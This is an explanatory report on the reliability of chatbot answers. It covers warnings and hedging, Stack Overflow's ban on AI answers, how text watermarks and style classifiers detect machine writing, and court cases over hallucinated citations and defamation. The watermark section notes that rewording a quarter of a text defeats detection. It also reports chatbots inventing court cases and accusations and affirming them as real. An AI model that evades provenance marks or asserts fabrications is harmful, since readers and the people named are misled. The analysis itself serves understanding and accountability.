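Chatbots often appeal to authority without providing a source. Biswas and Lin found phrases that invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9% of the checkable answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. About a third of the phrases they rechecked were false matches, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The second figure may be too low, because the saved records may have lost some links that users saw.

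Uncertain wording made little difference to what people did next. After an uncertain answer, the ratio of requests for evidence to acceptances was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. When the chatbot suggested checking, the two ratios were 23% and 24% higher. The wording may not have caused even these differences, because chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would have doubted anyway.

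A small share of conversations contained much of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). A program crash can make a user suspect that the answer was wrong, even without a warning label.

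### Do people ignore warnings, and does effort drive them away?

The experiments suggest that a warning can fall short even before people have had time to get used to it. Participants at Penn State saw the warning icon with only one answer, and it still wasn't enough. A common objection to warnings is that people soon ignore one that appears on every answer. Ignoring it is fairly reasonable, because it doesn't help them choose which answers to check.

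The objection is weaker if the warning appears only on answers that an automatic detector flags, and most of those flags are correct.

A second objection is that extra effort and doubt drive users away. The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues provides some evidence for this, since first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. Impersonal hedges didn't lower it, but they didn't clearly improve accuracy either. A company that chose its wording by asking users what they liked might pick the less effective version. However, the experiment measured stated intentions, and people sometimes keep using a product that annoys them.

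Some tools reduce the effort of checking. In the CSIRO experiment, people given passages rated their workload at 9.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 11.6 for those given the full document. The objection about effort therefore applies mainly to compulsory checks, which take time even when the answer is right.

Compulsory checks can take much less time per error caught if they appear only on answers that a detector flags as likely to be wrong. Suppose that 9% of answers are wrong, and that a check with passages takes 33 seconds and catches four errors in five. Checking every answer would take 55 minutes per hundred answers and catch about seven errors, or nearly eight minutes for each. If a detector flagged 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, checking only the flagged answers would mean about 16 checks per hundred answers. These would take nine minutes and catch about six errors,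 or about a minute and a half for each.

A company could also require checks only on subjects where mistakes are dangerous. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice, but only 42% said the same about role-playing, entertainment or games. A required check might therefore annoy fewer people on an answer about a drug dose than on a quiz answer.

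## Recognising answers written by a machine

When someone copies a chatbot's answer and posts it elsewhere under their own name, the warnings, links and confidence labels disappear. Readers then take the answer for the poster's own and may assume that the poster knows the subject or, on a programming forum, has run the code.

### The ban at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. Its moderators banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that people were posting thousands of these answers, often without the expertise or the willingness to check them. The answers looked good but were often wrong, and finding the fault could take a close reading by an expert. Anyone could produce an answer in seconds, so the volunteer reviewers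 couldn't keep up.

The ban was temporary at first, because the few moderators on duty that weekend didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. It was still in force in July 2026 and covers all generative AI, even when someone only uses it to reword their own answer. The one exception is the text on a user's profile. Moderators can penalise users for breaking the ban even if their posts would otherwise be acceptable.

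The policy still gives the low accuracy of AI answers as its main reason, a reason that has become less convincing as models have improved. The site's help pages add that users expect a human author and that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could already have asked for one, as DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports. These further reasons would hold even if the models were nearly always right.

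The site also tried showing a banner that reminded people of the ban. Stack Exchange (2024), the network that Stack Overflow belongs to, found that the banner reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated and had no significant effect on how many answers people wrote. But a flag only means that a reader suspected AI use, so some people may just have disguised their answers better.

### How well programmers spotted the errors

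For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers. The rate was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed.

In one study, 12 programmers, nearly all students, read pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They could run the code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow. They still failed to identify ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. Several said that the thorough, readable explanations had convinced them.

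The participants were better at recognising ChatGPT's style than its mistakes. They correctly identified its answer in 81% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing, mostly by its formal language, tidy structure and length. Their task was easier than a forum reader's, because they knew that one answer in each pair came from ChatGPT.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 52% is a poor guide to current models. The 39% may not apply to them either. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

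### How a watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but a program that has the secret rule behind it can test for it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method that repeats four steps for every token:

1. The software converts the previous token into a number, using a secret rule.
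2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The division looks random, but the same previous token always produces the same one.
3. It adds a constant, such as 2, to the model's raw score for each favoured token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Adding 2 to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by about 7.4. If the favoured tokens had a combined probability of 50%, this raises it to 88%. If the model was almost certain of a token outside the list, leaving the favoured tokens only 1%, their probability rises to about 7%. The watermark therefore affects the wording mainly where the model had several good options.

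The detector doesn't need the model. It applies the secret rule to each token in turn, recreates the lists and counts how many of the tokens were favoured. It then calculates a z-score, which measures how far that count is above what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of favoured tokens, T is the number of tokens tested, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is favoured each time. Suppose γ is one half and a 200-token answer contains 130 favoured tokens. A person who knew nothing of the rule would use about 100, so

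z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as watermarked when its z-score is above 4, which should happen for only about three in 100,000 texts written without the watermark. In their test on 200-token watermarked passages from a small model, the passages had an average of 159.5 favoured tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages.

Repetition can distort the calculation. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a person who writes the full name thirty times gets thirty favoured tokens. To correct for this, the researchers count each repeated pair only once.

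### Why short answers are hard to test

The expected count grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the random variation around it grows only with the square root of the length. A short answer therefore needs a much more lopsided count than a long one to pass the same test.

| Tokens tested | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Needed for z above 4 | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 95% |
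| 50 | 25 | 40 | 80% |
| 200 | 100 | 129 | 65% |
| 800 | 400 | 457 | 57% |

A 20-token answer with 13 favoured tokens has the same share of them as the 200-token example, but its z-score is only 1.3. About 13% of human-written texts of that length would have at least as many by chance. An answer with fewer than 16 tokens, such as "The museum opened on 11 May 1986", can't reach a z-score of 4 even if every token is favoured.

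Another problem is that factual answers leave the model little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". Short factual replies, which make up a large part of question answering, are therefore about the worst material for a watermark.

In OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, detection depended on both the length and the subject of the passage. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. When a quarter of the words in a passage had changed, the detection rate fell to 17%. OpenAI used a much looser threshold than Kirchenbauer's, aiming for false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts.

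### SynthID-Text and its current use

Google DeepMind's watermark SynthID-Text, which its researchers described in Nature in 2024, keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the idea with a sentence that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match the numbers. When Google tried the watermark on some of Gemini's users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference.

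Claude uses a version of the same method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covered every current Claude model worldwide by early December 2026, though it may be unreliable in some older models under certain settings. In October, OpenAI announced a narrower approach, with textGrain for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU and as an option for developers everywhere.

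Someone replied to *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, on Google's developer forum, that text from Gemini's programming interface had no watermark. The same person later checked with the team and corrected the reply to say that the text did have one.

Few people can test text for any of these marks. Google's public detector handles images, video and audio but not text. OpenAI accepts applications for access from researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic gives access to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, educational organisations and a few other groups, and plans to add more. A forum moderator checking a suspicious answer would need access to all three companies' detectors, because each finds only its own company's mark. Even then, finding no mark would not rule out a model that has no watermark.

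A positive result also doesn't show who did the thinking. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could test positive after Claude only tidied it up. Anthropic considers this unlikely for light proofreading, which leaves few words to carry the watermark. In a translation, however, Claude chooses every word. If a French engineer writes an answer from experience and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark even though the knowledge is the engineer's.

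### Classifiers that judge style

Developers train a classifier on large numbers of human-written and machine-written texts, and it learns which features distinguish the two. Kabir's participants similarly relied on formal language and tidy structure. Claude's maker mentions two such features of AI writing: the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". A classifier needs no secret key and can test text from any model, including those without a watermark. Pangram, which classed some of the sources used by AI search engines as machine-written, is a classifier, and Substack has built it into its newsletter platform.

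Early classifiers were poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Better ones have appeared since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors and found that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero.

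A detector with a low average error rate can still make many mistakes on some writers' work. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors classed about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made hardly any mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. The result is too old to count against current products, but it is a good reason to test a detector on writing by the people it will be used on.

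False accusations can be common even when a detector is accurate. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 forum answers are machine-written, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 190 machine-written answers and 98 human ones, so about a third of the flagged answers were written by people. On Stack Overflow, a wrongly accused user could lose the post and the reputation points it earned, and repeated findings could lead to a suspension. The user would also struggle to prove they wrote the answer, since hardly anyone keeps drafts of a forum answer.

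Watermarks have an advantage over classifiers in avoiding false alarms. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark by accident. The rate of chance matches can be calculated from the watermark's secret rule, and it should be about the same for a novelist and for someone in their first year of learning English. A classifier's false-alarm rate may differ between kinds of writer, so someone has to measure it for each.

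Rewriting a machine-written answer weakens both watermark detection and classifiers, because it replaces the word choices that carry a watermark and can remove the patterns that a classifier uses. A negative result from either method is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Labelling duties in the European Union

Companies started to watermark text on this scale largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, under an amendment that came into force on 27 July (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026; Usercentrics).

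| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest | The professional user | 2 August 2026 |

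Public-interest text need not be labelled if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray. In June, the European Commission finalised a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply.

These rules do little to help readers of programming forums. The chatbot's maker has to mark the answer, but a hobbyist who pastes it under their own name is not a professional user, and a fix for a broken script is seldom a matter of public interest. Readers would therefore have to rely on a mark they cannot see and probably cannot test for. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

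### Origin and truth

It can still help to know where an answer came from, because forum users who all pasted from the same chatbot aren't independent sources.

Even a perfect detector would show only where an answer came from. Finding out whether the answer is true requires testing its content, such as by running the code or checking the claim against documents. Machine-written answers were often right even in 2023. Deleting every ChatGPT answer in Kabir's sample would have removed about 270 answers with errors and nearly 250 without any.

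## Who is legally responsible for a wrong answer

When a chatbot's false answer causes a loss, the loss may fall on the person who relied on the answer, the business that offered the chatbot on its website, or the company that built the system. Few laws deal with this directly, so courts have mostly applied older rules on lawyers' duties, careless advice and defamation.

Many wrong answers break no law. Google's wrong year for the Marley museum damaged nobody's reputation, and a reader who was merely misinformed by it would have no legal claim.

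### Lawyers who file invented citations

In Mata v. Avianca, an injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

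The case was widely reported, and Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls "naively" assuming that the story would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. Charlotin's database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually citations, so it can't include inventions that nobody noticed. It held 1,545 cases worldwide on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI. About five cases a day were added between those dates, though some may be older decisions.

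In Noland v. Land of the Free, decided in September 2025, California's Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because the opposing lawyers hadn't reported the fake quotations.

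Holding the lawyer responsible for a false citation makes sense because a lawyer can look one up in a minute or two, and a case that doesn't exist is one of the easiest hallucinations to catch. Fines haven't stopped lawyers from filing made-up citations, although nobody knows how many more there would have been without the fines. Penalties give lawyers a reason to check, but they may have little effect on those who never suspect that a citation could be false.

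### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business that puts a chatbot on its website has a harder time blaming the user. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still get a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied six days later. The airline refused, because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

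The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it comes from Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline didn't explain. In his view the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

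Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Business Law Today notes that the decision has limited authority because it comes from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also argued its case poorly and failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The chatbot conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked.

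The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Someone who gets a wrong answer about Air Canada's fares from a general chatbot can't use this argument against the airline, because the airline didn't provide the answer.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Most of the prominent claims against makers of answering systems have come from people the answers were about. Defamation law protects them against false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, they generally have to show that the defendant made a false factual statement about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. A private person may only need to prove negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fault is hard to prove when a model composes each answer on demand and no employee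 sees it.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, according to the ABA Journal. After more requests, it produced a summary containing an invented allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the allegation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

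Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judgment at length. Judge Tracie Cason gave three separate reasons for it:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.
- Walters had not shown fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to hallucinate, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. He also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer was probably false.
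- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the claim was too weak to reveal much about stronger ones. The only known reader didn't believe the answer. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that the claim would also struggle in England, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation.

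Cason's reasoning on fault could affect stronger claims too. She gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce errors. OpenAI's expert had called those efforts industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence against this. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to essentially set the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard.

### Defamation claims against Google

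A claimant may find it easier to prove fault if the company knew about the false statements and did nothing. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, makes this argument in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026). He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault. Google doesn't claim that they are true. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of these statements appeared.

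In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams allowed the case to continue, without finding that Google had defamed anyone. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations and considers only whether he could possibly win.

Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output, including statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had been deliberately engineered to be biased against him. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the chatbot unreliable while relying on its output. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that these statements were accurate. Google's objection looks strong, however. Language models can produce exact but false figures, and the number of users is probably invented unless the chatbot had access to usage records. Google's records may settle this later.

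Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a more concrete claim of harm. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled their contracts after reading in a Google search that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No government had ever sued the company. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court, but the ruling doesn't address whether Google is liable.

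### The Munich ruling

A regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false statements about two related publishing companies in AI Overviews (LG München I, judgment of 28 May 2026).

In January 2026 someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and advised customers not to pay unjustified bills. It had connected the publishers with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made. The first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

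Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts require a search engine to act on an unlawful result only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews, which have their own wording and structure and in this case contained claims that appeared in none of the results. Google can also compare an Overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. People need search results to find information online, but they can manage without the summary.

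The judges' most persuasive argument was that Google's position could leave some victims with no remedy against anyone. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made, and if Google had to remove only obvious violations, a victim whose case needed closer examination might have no remedy against Google either. This argument is weaker when an Overview accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, because the victim can then sue the page's author.

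The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awarded no damages. Under German law, the publishers could get such an order without proving fault, which largely explains why they succeeded where Walters failed. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the ruling is not final and that Google said it would appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but the court found that in this case they had added to it.

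### The legal effect of disclaimers

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in the Walters case because the only person who read the false answer had seen them repeatedly and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Walters argued that the same warnings showed how well OpenAI knew it was circulating false information, as Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports. Cason answered that knowing some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular one is. Goldman remarks that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in suing over hallucinations.

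In the Starbuck case, Adams left the issue for later because she had no evidence of which warnings users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so a claim there could survive even if every known reader was sceptical.

In Munich, Google's lawyers argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement isn't lawful just because readers could discover that it is false. They compared an Overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article corrects it. They added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

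It seems right that a company shouldn't be able to promote a feature for saving people the trouble of reading the sources, and then defend its errors by saying people should have read them. A disclaimer is also addressed to readers, and the person defamed never agreed to it. It protects that person only if it makes readers doubt the false statement, and experiments suggest that general warnings seldom do. Tedone adds that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that readers are sceptical.

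### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

American websites are usually not liable for what their users post. Section 230 of a 1996 law bars treating them as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to fit that definition itself, in which case the sentence doesn't come from "another" provider. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. But a company could reply that its system only condenses what others have published. That argument is stronger when an answer accurately quotes a defamatory page than when the accusation appears in no source, as in Munich.

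No US court has settled the matter, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which suggests that the Wolf River case may test it. Google based its request to dismiss the Starbuck case on arguments about publication, actual malice and damages, not on Section 230.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

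But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, except where the property or data is used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so Moffatt's air fare and Wolf River's lost contracts would fall outside it.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old rules that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction.

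The law is less clear if a chatbot gives the same advice. The answer is information, but the software that generated it is a product, and an injured user could argue that software which recommends dangerous treatments is defective. Courts will have to decide whether to treat the answer as published information, like a newspaper column, or as a product defect. The defect argument seems stronger for an app sold to calculate drug doses than for a general chatbot.

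### Liability as a safeguard

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that liability is one of the best ways to make companies care about accuracy. They see no reason to excuse a company for using a machine if it would be liable for the work of a human writer or adviser. Excusing it would give companies an incentive to replace people with AI to escape responsibility. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability might make some uses of AI unprofitable.

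Their comparison works well for Air Canada, which would have been responsible for an employee's careless advice. It is less useful for defamation in the United States, where a newspaper isn't automatically liable for a reporter's false statement. Even if AI were treated like a human writer, the claimant would still have to prove fault. According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, the Walters ruling already encourages AI companies to behave well and gives journalists a reason not to rely on chatbots.

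Liability can also make a company too cautious. It pays for the harm from wrong answers but receives only a small part of the benefit from right ones. Suppose that a wrong answer about a named person costs the company $10 in damages on average, and a right one earns it one cent. The company should then answer only when it is at least 99.9% sure (10/10.01). If the right answer is worth $1 to the user, and $10 is also the harm to the person named, answering does more good than harm above about 91% (10/11). The company would withhold every answer between those two levels. (The figures are invented.)

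Legal threats may already have led OpenAI to block some answers. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to give certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking his name keeps ChatGPT from repeating the claim, but it also blocks true answers that name him or anyone who shares his name.

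Most wrong answers cause losses too small to sue over, so companies may have too little financial reason to prevent them. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 100,000 people $20 each, or $2 million in total, and the company could have prevented it for $500,000. If one person in a thousand claims the money back, the company pays $2,000 and has no financial reason to fix the fault. Combining many small claims in one lawsuit can help, but users may get different answers, and few keep a record of them. Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had written.
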